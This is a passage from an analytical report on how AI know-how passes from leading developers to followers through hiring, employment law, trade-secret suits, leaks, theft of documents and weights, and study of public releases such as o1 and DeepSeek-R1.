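| April | Muse Spark | 52 | Behind three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Level with GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 62 | Third, behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 |
| October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 |

Positions on this index are more useful than scores because the index itself changes. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from above 62 in September to 53 in October because of another such change. Meta went from far behind the leader to close behind it in about 15 months from the start of the hiring drive.

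The recruits' contribution to this is hard to isolate because Meta made other changes over the same period. Its capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, and it trained the October models at a new data centre that draws around a gigawatt of power. It reorganised its AI teams and cut about 600 jobs from them in October 2025. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the new unit was also training on outputs from other companies' open-weight models.

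The weakness of Llama 4 is some evidence that the recruits mattered. Meta was already among the world's largest buyers of AI chips when it made that model, so a lack of compute can't easily explain why it was so weak. The nine months spent rebuilding the training method suggest that Meta lacked know-how instead. That is consistent with Song, Almeida and Wu's finding about companies that depend less on their earlier work, since Meta put the recruits in a new unit and let them replace the old method. Hiring was probably necessary for Meta to catch up this fast, but it would probably have achieved much less at a company without Meta's chips.

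Meta also had trouble keeping the people it had paid to recruit, and those who leave take what they learned at Meta with them. At least two returned to OpenAI within weeks of joining, and Axios reports that several prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI.

### Chinese developers and American laboratories

Chinese companies have hired a few senior people from leading American AI companies. Wu Yonghui, who had spent 17 years at Google and worked on its Gemini models, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead basic research in its AI unit. Yao Shunyu, a researcher at OpenAI known for his work on agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), joined Tencent later that year, and in December Tencent named him its chief AI scientist. Song, Almeida and Wu found that engineers who moved to another country passed on about as much knowledge as those who moved within one, so distance alone probably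 doesn't protect the American companies' knowledge.

DeepSeek got close to the frontier with few hires from leading developers. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on its papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Only about a quarter had ever had an American affiliation, and most of those had spent just a year in the country. A year at an American university teaches a researcher much less about a leading developer's methods than a job on its training team would. Hiring is therefore unlikely to explain DeepSeek's results, though a few well-placed people could have an outsized effect.

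More AI researchers move from China to the United States than the other way. Seven of the eleven recruits Meta named in June 2025 had taken their first degrees in China. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, found in 2025 that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one. Most of these people came as students and learned to build large models in the United States, so they brought talent but few Chinese methods. If more of them went home, Chinese developers would gain people with years of experience at the leading developers. Chinese developers also guard their staff. The Information, a technology news site, reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek had some employees hand in their passports.

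### Non-compete clauses and paid leave

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a rival for a fixed time after leaving. California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, has refused to enforce such clauses against employees since the nineteenth century. A stronger ban took effect in January 2024. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* explains that it lets employees sue over a void clause, covers agreements signed in other states, and required employers to tell staff that their existing clauses were void.

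The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-compete clauses helped Silicon Valley overtake the computer industry around Boston. Trade-secret law is a weak barrier because an employer has to prove what a former employee used. A non-compete clause avoids this problem by keeping the employee away from rivals until much of what he knows is out of date. Massachusetts enforced these clauses, so knowledge moved between companies less freely there than in California. Each Silicon Valley employer lost some secrets to its rivals but learned some of theirs, and the whole district advanced faster.

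Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested part of this in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), using monthly survey data on college-educated men in the computer industry. About 2.4 per cent of the men changed employers in an average month, and living in Silicon Valley raised the rate by about 0.8 percentage points. Computer workers elsewhere in California changed employers about as often as those in the Valley, which points to something statewide, such as the law. But Californians in other industries didn't change employers more often than people in other states. The law may therefore matter only where workers already have strong reasons to change jobs, or California's computer industry may differ in some way the survey didn't record.

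Cleaner evidence comes from Michigan, which began enforcing non-compete clauses in 1985, apparently by accident, when it replaced an old statute. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found in 2009 that inventors there then changed employers less often than inventors in comparable states. They found the largest fall among inventors with narrow specialities, which many frontier AI researchers also have.

Britain allows non-compete clauses if a court finds them reasonable, and companies there also use long notice periods during which employees stay at home on full pay. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some of its London staff from joining rivals for up to a year in this way. If the details of a recipe lose half their value every six months, as guessed above, they would lose three-quarters of it during a year at home. The leader pays a salary for no work, which is cheap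 if the researcher knows about an unreleased model. However, some good people will refuse a job that they can't easily leave. Chinese law allows non-compete clauses of up to two years for senior and technical staff, as long as the employer pays compensation.

### Shares that employees have not yet earned

AI companies pay their staff largely in shares that vest, meaning the employee earns them over several years. A four-year schedule is common, traditionally with nothing earned until the end of the first year. Someone who leaves halfway through gives up the other half, so a rival that wants to hire her has to offer about that much more than it otherwise would. If her unvested shares are worth $20 million, Meta can easily afford to replace them, but most start-ups can't. Vesting therefore hinders poorer companies that are trying to catch up more than it slows hiring as a whole.

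Competition has weakened even this barrier. In 2025 OpenAI first shortened and then dropped the waiting period before new employees start to earn shares. This makes it easier to recruit people who worry about losing their jobs early, but it also means they forfeit less if they leave. An expected stock-market flotation strengthens the barrier until it happens. Axios reports that some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies go public, and that Amodei has worried about recruits coming to Anthropic for the money.

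### Trade-secret suits

California does not stop engineers from joining a rival, so employers there turn to trade-secret law. American companies filed 1,552 federal trade-secret suits in 2025, about 20 per cent more than in 2024 and the most since the current federal law took effect in 2016, according to figures that Mondaq cites. The suit most relevant to AI developers is xAI's against OpenAI.

In the summer of 2025, eight xAI engineers and executives left for OpenAI. xAI sued OpenAI in September, alleging that some of them had taken confidential material, including source code for its Grok models, and that OpenAI had encouraged this. It said several of them had talked to the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had downloaded xAI files while negotiating their job offers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to refile it.

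Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* explains why the evidence wasn't enough. Courts in some states accept that a person who moves to a very similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets, but California rejects this idea because it would have the same effect as a non-compete clause. xAI therefore had to show that OpenAI itself had acquired or used a secret or had pushed someone to take one. It had described what the employees did before they joined OpenAI, but not anything OpenAI did with the files.

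xAI's second attempt concentrated on one engineer, Xuechen Li, who had given a presentation to OpenAI while it was recruiting him. xAI claimed that he had disclosed its post-training methods for Grok 4. The judge found no good reason to infer that OpenAI's staff knew they were seeing xAI's trade secrets. She also held that merely receiving a secret that a candidate volunteers doesn't count as acquiring it under the law. On 15 June she dismissed the case for good, saying that another attempt would be "futile", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports.

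The case isn't over. xAI gave notice on 13 July that it would appeal, and OpenAI asked the same day for more than $1 million in legal costs (Blumberg, *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on as Apple secrets fight revs up*). The judge refused the costs on 30 September because xAI's allegations, though inadequate, weren't "objectively specious" (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*). A developer that sues over departing staff in California will probably lose if it has no more evidence than xAI had, but it may not have to pay the other side's legal costs.

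xAI did achieve one thing, and ironically it hurt its case. Early on it won a temporary order that kept Li out of OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of any confidential information he held. OpenAI then withdrew his job offer. Since he never started work there, xAI couldn't argue that OpenAI had used what he took. A suit against one engineer can evidently stop that engineer, even when a suit against the new employer fails.

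The use of a trade secret is harder to prove in AI than in older industries. A manufacturer can often tell when a rival starts using its process, but an outsider can't easily tell from a finished model whether a particular file or method went into it. A court might not order the rival to open its records until the accuser has produced some evidence. Knowledge that a recruit remembers is even harder to trace than a file. If the ruling stands, California law will mostly restrict people who take files and employers who ask for them, and careful hiring will continue as before.

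Apple's suit, filed on 10 July 2026, alleges that OpenAI deliberately sought its secrets, conduct that was missing from xAI's complaint. The suit concerns devices rather than models, but it could affect how every AI company interviews candidates. Apple claims that an engineer downloaded its files after he had moved to OpenAI, and that OpenAI's hardware chief used secret project names to question candidates and told them to bring real components to interviews. These claims are unproven, and OpenAI denies any interest in other companies' secrets. OpenAI has also accused one of its former employees of taking confidential files about an unreleased AI product to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

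In October a judge ordered OpenAI to give Apple interview guides and technical presentations from its recruitment of former Apple staff, but refused Apple's request for fast access to research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026) also reports that the two sides' forensic experts disagree about whether OpenAI used one of the files. Even if OpenAI wins, recruiters elsewhere now know that a court may read their interview notes, which is a good reason to ask candidates less about their current work.

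### Licence-and-hire deals

Sometimes a large company hires a start-up's team without buying the start-up. It pays to license the start-up's technology and hires the founders and many of the staff, and the start-up uses the fee to repay its investors. Microsoft did this with Inflection in March 2024 for a reported $650 million. Amazon did it with Adept that June, and in August Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to Character.AI, largely to bring back Shazeer, who had left in 2021. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion for a licence from Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, and hired its chief executive.

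This kind of deal removes several obstacles that slow ordinary hiring. The licence lets the recruits keep using their code and methods. They arrive as a team, and their old employer has agreed not to sue. The parties may also avoid the months of delay a merger review can bring, though this is less certain than it was. In September 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger, and then cleared the deal.

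Hiring experienced staff has had mixed results. Microsoft had plenty of compute and hired most of Inflection's staff, but the new group's first large model, released as a preview in August 2025, ranked only 13th on LMArena, a site where users compare answers from different models. A contract with OpenAI had restricted the work Microsoft could do on its own, so the ranking doesn't reflect hiring alone, but it is a reason not to read too much into Meta's result. Shazeer helped lead Google's Gemini models after his return and left for OpenAI about two years later, though Google kept the licence and whatever he had taught his colleagues.

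### Whether moves in both directions favour the leaders

Hiring may widen the gap between leaders and followers. If staff move in every direction, leaders should learn from followers too, and leaders can offer recruits more compute and often more valuable shares. Evidence for this comes from SignalFire, an American venture capital firm, which reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic was already one of the leaders by then.

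*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records from 58 countries to map how AI staff moved between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. Among companies that hired any AI staff from other companies in a given year, the top tenth took 55.8 per cent of the recruits in 2010 and 73.0 per cent in 2022.

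They also estimated how strongly past hiring attracts more hiring. In their model, the number of new recruits rises with the company's total past recruits raised to a power α. If α is 1, a company with ten times the past recruits attracts ten times the new ones. For AI staff, α was 1.046 in the United States and 1.239 in Southeast Asia, so such a company would attract about 11 and 17 times as many new recruits, respectively. For other staff, α was slightly below 1 in all three regions. Companies that are already ahead therefore have an extra advantage in hiring AI staff, though it is small in the United States.

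Leading companies didn't keep their positions for long, however. Li and colleagues defined the core as the top tenth of companies by importance in the network. In an average year, 72.6 per cent of companies in the American AI core stayed there, compared with 90.5 per cent in the core for other kinds of staff. These records count anyone whose job description contains an AI term, and the ten most central American companies in 2022 included Walmart and General Motors, so they are weak evidence about the few hundred people who build frontier models. They do show that other companies can still enter the core when a few companies take most of the recruits.

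The number of people each developer recruits doesn't show how much knowledge it gains. If a leader and a follower exchange one engineer, the follower learns about methods it doesn't have, while the leader mostly hears about methods it has already used or rejected, plus anything the follower discovered for itself. An even exchange therefore narrows the gap in knowledge. The leader can still benefit more overall if it attracts more of the best researchers, since they will find the next methods. No study of frontier developers has compared the leader's gain in future discoveries with the follower's immediate gain in knowledge.

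Which effect is larger probably depends on the follower. Meta could outbid the leaders and had the chips to use what its recruits knew, and it closed most of its gap with them. Smaller followers lose people faster than they can replace them. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, lost four of its co-founders within a year. The fourth to leave, Lilian Weng, was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on using AI systems to improve their successors.

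## Leaks, rumours and theft

A leading developer's knowledge can also reach followers without any staff changing jobs. An employee may talk too freely, someone may publish the wrong file, a supplier may expose its customers' data, or a thief may copy documents or model weights. These leaks differ in how much information gets out and how directly a follower can use it.

| Kind of leak | What usually gets out | What a follower can do with it |
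|---|---|---|
| Talk among researchers | Which approach a leader uses or has given up | Choose between methods it already knows |
| Press reports of unreleased work | A project's existence and a rough idea of its results | Move people and compute to that line of work |
| Accidental publication | Product code, plans, draft announcements | Copy features and prepare for a launch |
| Exposure through suppliers | Training tasks and the rules for grading them | Train on the same or similar tasks |
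| Theft of documents | Detailed designs for hardware, software or training | Skip part of the engineering, if it has similar machines |
| Loss of the weights | The finished model | Run and adapt the model at once |

### Talk among researchers

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without describing its design. That June George Hotz, an American programmer and entrepreneur, said on a podcast that it consisted of eight models with 220 billion weights each. Soumith Chintala, a senior engineer at Meta, replied on Twitter that he had heard much the same, and that people pass such information around but don't want to say it out loud. OpenAI did not confirm the claim.

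Hotz was describing a mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network, so a very large model costs less to run. Google researchers had published the idea years before. The rumour gave other developers more reason to think it worked at the frontier, which helps a research manager choose among dozens of published ideas. Mistral released an open-weight mixture of experts that December, but the company could have developed it from the public papers alone.

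Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research organisation Redwood Research, says in Buck and Anders's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that he often gets good gossip about one AI company from friends at another. The people he knows through safety research mostly tell him only what their employers would approve of, but other researchers occasionally volunteer what seems to be important proprietary information.

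Companies can still be badly wrong about what their rivals have heard. As Shlegeris understands it, while OpenAI was secretly training models to reason, it wrongly assumed that the other companies already knew about the method.

### The reports on Q*

On 22 November 2023, the press reported that OpenAI had an unreleased project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). According to the reports, the model could solve school-level mathematics problems, and some employees considered it a major advance. OpenAI released o1-preview, the reasoning model that grew out of this work, almost ten months later, on 12 September 2024.

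Developers trying to catch up knew the name Q* and a rough result, but not the method. Many outsiders guessed that Q* searched through possible solution steps, as game-playing programs search through moves. OpenAI later described a simpler method for o1. It had used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train the model to write a long reasoning trace. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had tried a tree search while developing R1 and had not got it to work well at scale, so a developer that acted on the popular guess could have lost months.

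The Q* reports could have given followers a ten-month head start. But no rival released a comparable model before o1, and several did within months of seeing it. A vague report therefore seems to help followers much less than a working model that people can try. DeepSeek did publish a reinforcement-learning method for mathematics in February 2024 and later used it for R1, but it may well have begun that work before anyone outside OpenAI had heard of Q*.

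### Accidental publication

Anthropic made two such mistakes within a week in March 2026. On 26 March *Fortune* reported that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could read them, including a draft announcement of Claude Mythos. The draft described it as the most capable model Anthropic had built. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, so the leak gave its rivals twelve days' notice, enough time to move a launch date but not to train a new model.

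On 31 March Anthropic accidentally included the readable source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, in a public release. The release exposed roughly half a million lines of code for the software that gives the model tools and instructions and keeps track of long tasks, but not the model's weights. Copies spread within hours, and programmers began rewriting the software in other languages while Anthropic was still sending takedown requests.

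This code was probably more useful to followers than the early news of Mythos, because better surrounding software can help with the long tasks on which open-weight models are weakest. But performance depends mostly on the model, and anyone who copied Claude Code still needed a model to use with it.

### Contractors and suppliers

Leading developers buy much of their post-training material from companies that hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write tasks and mark answers. One of these companies, Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, told its staff on 31 March 2026 that attackers had breached its systems. Hackers claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. Reports that this included customers' datasets and details of secret projects are unconfirmed, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup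 that works with companies including OpenAI*.

Files like these could show a follower which skills a leader is trying to teach its models. One of Mercor's projects for Meta taught models to check their answers against several internet sources. The tasks and grading rules themselves would be more valuable, since a rival could train on them directly. But WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the exposed data would meaningfully help a competitor.

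Meta stopped all work with Mercor, and OpenAI began investigating which of its training data the attackers might have seen. Mercor also faced at least seven class-action suits over its contractors' personal information, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). Meta had still not resumed work in late July, but Mercor's first-half revenue was up 70 per cent, to $614 million, according to Qiezi's *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In November investors valued the company at $20 billion, twice its value before the breach (PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*, 2026). Its other customers apparently considered the risk acceptable or had no better alternative.

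Suppliers also pass on know-how without any breach. They sell reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces (a copy of a slide-making program, for example) with tasks and a way to score the model's attempts. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates that American companies sell about half a billion dollars' worth of data, including such environments, to Chinese developers. Many environments are faulty and waste compute, so Chinese developers reportedly ask for the same ones that Anthropic and OpenAI bought, assuming those work.

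A leading developer can pay four or five times the normal price for exclusive rights to a training environment, but the supplier can still avoid repeating its mistakes when it builds a similar one for someone else. Suppliers also have a reason to sell quickly and widely, because environments lose value as models improve. ChinaTalk cites a study in which models' practice attempts took up more than 70 per cent of the time spent training in such environments. The figure shows that there is a lot of compute to save, but not how much a well-tested environment saves.

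Sales of training data to Chinese developers seem likely to grow. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and wants more Chinese model developers as customers. The founders of the rival data companies Micro1 and Scale AI, who would gain if Mercor lost customers, have criticised it for selling to China, and Mercor's chief executive denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models (Kulikova, *AI-market billionaires fall out over Mercor*).

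### Insiders and intruders

Stolen documents can contain far more detail than anyone could pass on in conversation. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. The pages described the hardware and software for training models rather than the models themselves. They covered Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

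While still at Google, Ding founded a Chinese start-up called Zhisuan. In a document he circulated in November 2023, the company said of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. That was optimistic, because a description of a chip and the software written for it are of limited use to a company that can't get the chip made. Zhisuan developed a software platform for training AI models but hasn't become known for any leading model.

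A jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In that ruling, he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing twelve days later, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort". He sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*).

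Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up funding programme MiraclePlus, and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified "necessary measures" in response (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). MiraclePlus denies ever investing in Zhisuan (The Straits Times, *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*).

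*The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public. Researchers on such a forum may discuss what failed and what they suspect, so it is one of the few places where a thief could find something close to tacit knowledge written down.

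### Losing the weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with between 7 and 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. As with OPT-175B, it gave the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Within days programmers had the smallest version running on laptops. Meta had needed about 21 days on 2,048 chips to train the largest version, and the leak made it available to people who could not have afforded to train it themselves.

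Meta's paper had already described the models' design and training data. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used public information to train their own versions of the smaller models, finishing in June. The leak therefore gave people the smaller models about three months sooner than they would otherwise have had them.

Meta asked websites to remove the leaked Llama weights, without much success, and two American senators wrote to Zuckerberg demanding an explanation. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download. The leak may have made that decision easier, since the earlier weights were already public.

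Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. Its CEO, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that a customer's employee had published a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. Both companies had given the weights to outsiders, so neither leak involved a break-in. Neither model was at the frontier, so these cases provide little evidence of how well leading developers protect their best models.

### A finished model compared with a method

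If a follower with enough chips obtains a leader's newest weights, its lag falls almost to zero that day. It can adapt the model and generate as much training data from it as it likes, without going through the leader's API. But the weights don't include the leader's training data, software or record of failed experiments, so the follower has to build the next generation with its own methods, and its lag grows again in the meantime.

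An algorithmic secret gives a follower nothing to run on the first day but improves every model it trains afterwards. DeepMind's Chinchilla result is a good example because it is so short. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model has N weights and trains on D tokens, training takes about 6ND operations. DeepMind found that for a fixed amount of compute the best model comes from about 20 tokens per weight. Putting D = 20N into the formula gives

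N ≈ √(C / 120)

where C is the total number of operations. For the 3 × 10²³ operations that OpenAI spent on GPT-3, the best size is about 50 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens. OpenAI had used 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. A follower that learned the ratio of 20 to 1 over dinner could get a better model out of the same chips on its next run.

The earlier formula for compute and lag gives a rough value for such a secret. If g is 13, a method that makes compute three times as effective shortens the follower's lag by about five months. The follower gets no benefit until it finishes a training run, and the benefit lasts only until it would have found the method anyway.

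Weights are also easier to guard. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte each, so a company can make it slow to steal by limiting how fast data leaves its servers. Anthropic adopted such limits in May 2025. A year earlier, *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research institute RAND, described 38 ways of stealing weights and proposed five levels of protection. Most such measures don't protect a ratio that an engineer can remember. To protect that, a company has to restrict what its researchers tell one another, which slows their work.

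### What an insider knows

Shlegeris has tried to estimate how much an insider knows that a well-informed outsider does not. He guesses that a job at a frontier company, with all the private information that normally comes with it, would be as useful to him as a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know roughly 2.5 months from now.

He reaches this by going through the kinds of information an employee gets. He would most like to know how companies train their models to behave safely, what goes wrong, and how managers react when it does. Early news of what models can do matters less to him. OpenAI finished the first stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before its release, but he thinks competition now makes companies release models much sooner. He puts algorithms and model designs last, because few of them have changed what outsiders need to know about safety.

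Company employees whom Buck Shlegeris and Anders asked gave a similar figure on average, but nobody has done a proper survey. The figure also depends on how many rumours Shlegeris already hears, and a less well-connected researcher would learn more from taking the job. A new employee wouldn't learn rival companies' secrets, or all of the new company's.

The estimate also measures how useful the information is for making AI safe, while a follower wants it for other purposes. For instance, Shlegeris considers the exact mix of training data unimportant, but a competitor would pay a great deal to know it. Using 2.5 months as the head start e in the lag formula would therefore be a mistake, because the same access could have a much higher commercial value.

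### How long secrets last

DeepMind published the Chinchilla result in March 2022, but Buck and Anders write that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew it. In January 2020 OpenAI had published a different rule, which was to put most extra compute into larger models. If nobody knew the Chinchilla result at that point, it stayed secret for at most 26 months. Developers who didn't know it wasted money on training. For example, in October 2021 Microsoft and NVIDIA announced a model with 530 billion weights that they had trained on only about half a token per weight.

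The method of training models to reason by reinforcement learning stayed secret for a shorter time. OpenAI had it in some form by November 2023, and DeepSeek published a working version 14 months later, in January 2025. But Shlegeris would still like to know the details of how the leading companies train their reasoning models, well over a year after the general method became public.

At least three companies seem to have known the Chinchilla result before outsiders did, which suggests that rivals' own research limits how long a secret can last. Suppose four rivals are looking for the same method, each would need 24 months on average, and their chances of finding it stay constant and independent. Then

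first rival to find it: 24 ÷ 4 = 6 months on average

last rival to find it: 24 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 50 months on average

A leader could lose its monopoly on a secret within six months, while the slowest follower might not learn it for four years. Usually somebody talks or publishes long before four years have passed. DeepMind, for example, could have kept its Chinchilla findings secret but published them, which made them available to everyone at once.

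### Whether secrets will matter more

Shlegeris doesn't think AI companies have "that much secret sauce". His main evidence is that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, although their makers have less compute and worse data. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues more generally that leads in AI disappear within months, and points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

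However, the leader may have had important secrets even if the gap is small. The follower may have narrowed the gap by training on the leader's outputs without learning its methods. Buck and Anders concede in a footnote that open-weight developers are probably further behind in algorithms than their models' abilities suggest. The follower may also have obtained the secrets, and outsiders would see the same short lag in either case.

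Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. OpenAI had dismissed him that April over an alleged leak, an accusation he disputed. He argued that the algorithmic secrets then under development could be worth a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in compute. With g at 13, that would be a lead of about 11 to 21 months. He predicted that without far better security, American companies would leak their key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

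That period ended in June 2026. Chinese developers did catch up on reasoning, but DeepSeek published its method, and no public evidence links it to a theft. The lags measured in 2026 were also much shorter than 11 months. So he seems to have been too pessimistic about espionage and probably overestimated the value of the secrets, although a successful theft might never become public.

His argument about the future has held up better. So far, a thief who takes a model's weights gets a product but not the ability to build its successor. This limit will matter less as models become good at AI research, because a stolen model could help the thief rediscover the methods its makers kept secret. The thief would need enough compute to run many copies and test their ideas, but would no longer need to steal the know-how separately.

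Shlegeris expects something similar, though he thinks insiders' advantage will shrink first, as competition forces companies to release models quickly. If AI then tripled the pace of research, an insider who is 2.5 months ahead would have seen the equivalent of 7.5 months of research at today's pace. Outsiders would get faster too if they could use the same models, so the leader's advantage would grow mainly if it kept its best research models to itself. Those models' weights would then be the most valuable thing it could lose.

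## Learning from what a release reveals

Followers can also learn a lot from a leader without theft or careless talk, because a company that wants customers has to let them use its model. A release proves that a result is possible, and it usually comes with documents and test scores. Anyone with an account can then study how the model behaves, what it costs and how fast it writes. If the developer publishes the weights, rivals can examine the model's internals and build on it.

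### Proof that it can be done

Suppose a research manager is considering a project that costs C, would be worth V if it worked, and has a probability p of working. It is worth starting if

p × V > C

If a project has a one in ten chance of success, its potential payoff has to be more than ten times its cost to justify the attempt. Once a rival releases a model that does the same thing, the chance of success rises towards certainty, and a payoff slightly above the cost is enough.

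In December 2024, shortly after DeepSeek released its V3 model, Sam Altman tweeted that "it is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works", as Mint reports. He had an obvious interest in making DeepSeek's work look easy. Anson Ho of Epoch AI makes the same point using the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister ran the first one in May 1954, and John Landy ran a faster one 46 days later. But Landy had been within about two seconds of four minutes since 1952, so Bannister's example can't fully explain Landy's success.

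A release shows that some method works but not which one, so a team with five plausible methods still has to choose between them.

### Documents and scores

Developers describe new models in papers, blog posts and system cards, which are reports on a model's safety tests and known weaknesses. Even a document with little technical detail can be useful to rivals. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, included two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. Accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem. Those charts may have been the most valuable part for a rival planning its budget, since they suggested that extra compute would keep improving results.

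The scores showed where the method helped most. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12 per cent of the AIME problems on average, and o1 solved 74 per cent. On graduate-level science questions, o1 raised the physics score from 59.5 to 92.8 per cent but the biology score only from 61.6 to 69.2. Human judges preferred o1's preview version to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. A follower could reasonably conclude that it should start with problems whose answers a program can check.

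OpenAI did not disclose the training problems, the exact algorithm, what it rewarded or how much compute it used. It published a few complete reasoning traces as examples but hid the rest from users, citing "competitive advantage" among other reasons.

### Behaviour, price and speed

The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, complained that customers had to pay for o1's hidden reasoning tokens without seeing them. A rival could still tell from the bill roughly how much the model wrote before answering, and so how much computing this kind of reasoning needed. A model's price is also an upper limit on what it costs to run, unless the company sells at a loss.

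Speed gives a clue to a model's size. To write a token, the chips normally have to read all the weights the model uses for that token from memory, so for a single user

tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ size of the active weights

Chips that together read 10 terabytes a second can generate at most 100 tokens a second if the active weights take up 100 gigabytes, and 200 if they take up 50. Based on the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models, Ho thinks they plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. These guesses are rough because the company may have put the smaller model on faster chips, or it may draft several tokens at once and check them together, which would let it exceed the limit calculated from the size of the weights.

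### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The race to copy o1 shows how far a follower can get with this kind of information. Two Chinese companies got there before Google.

| Date | Release | Days after o1-preview | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview | 0 | A model to try, scores, charts and sample traces |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek's preview of R1 | 69 | A test version on DeepSeek's website |
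| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba's QwQ | 77 | A preview model with its weights |
| 19 December 2024 | Google's Gemini Flash Thinking | 98 | An experimental model to try |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | Weights, full traces and the training method |

The followers had to find out for themselves what to reward. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek describe a simple solution. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (The model also earns a reward for laying out its answer correctly, which the example below ignores.) Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage, A:

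A = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16

If four of the 16 attempts are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 81 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, compared with 15 per cent for a model that solves it one time in a hundred. The method therefore works much better on a model that already has some ability.

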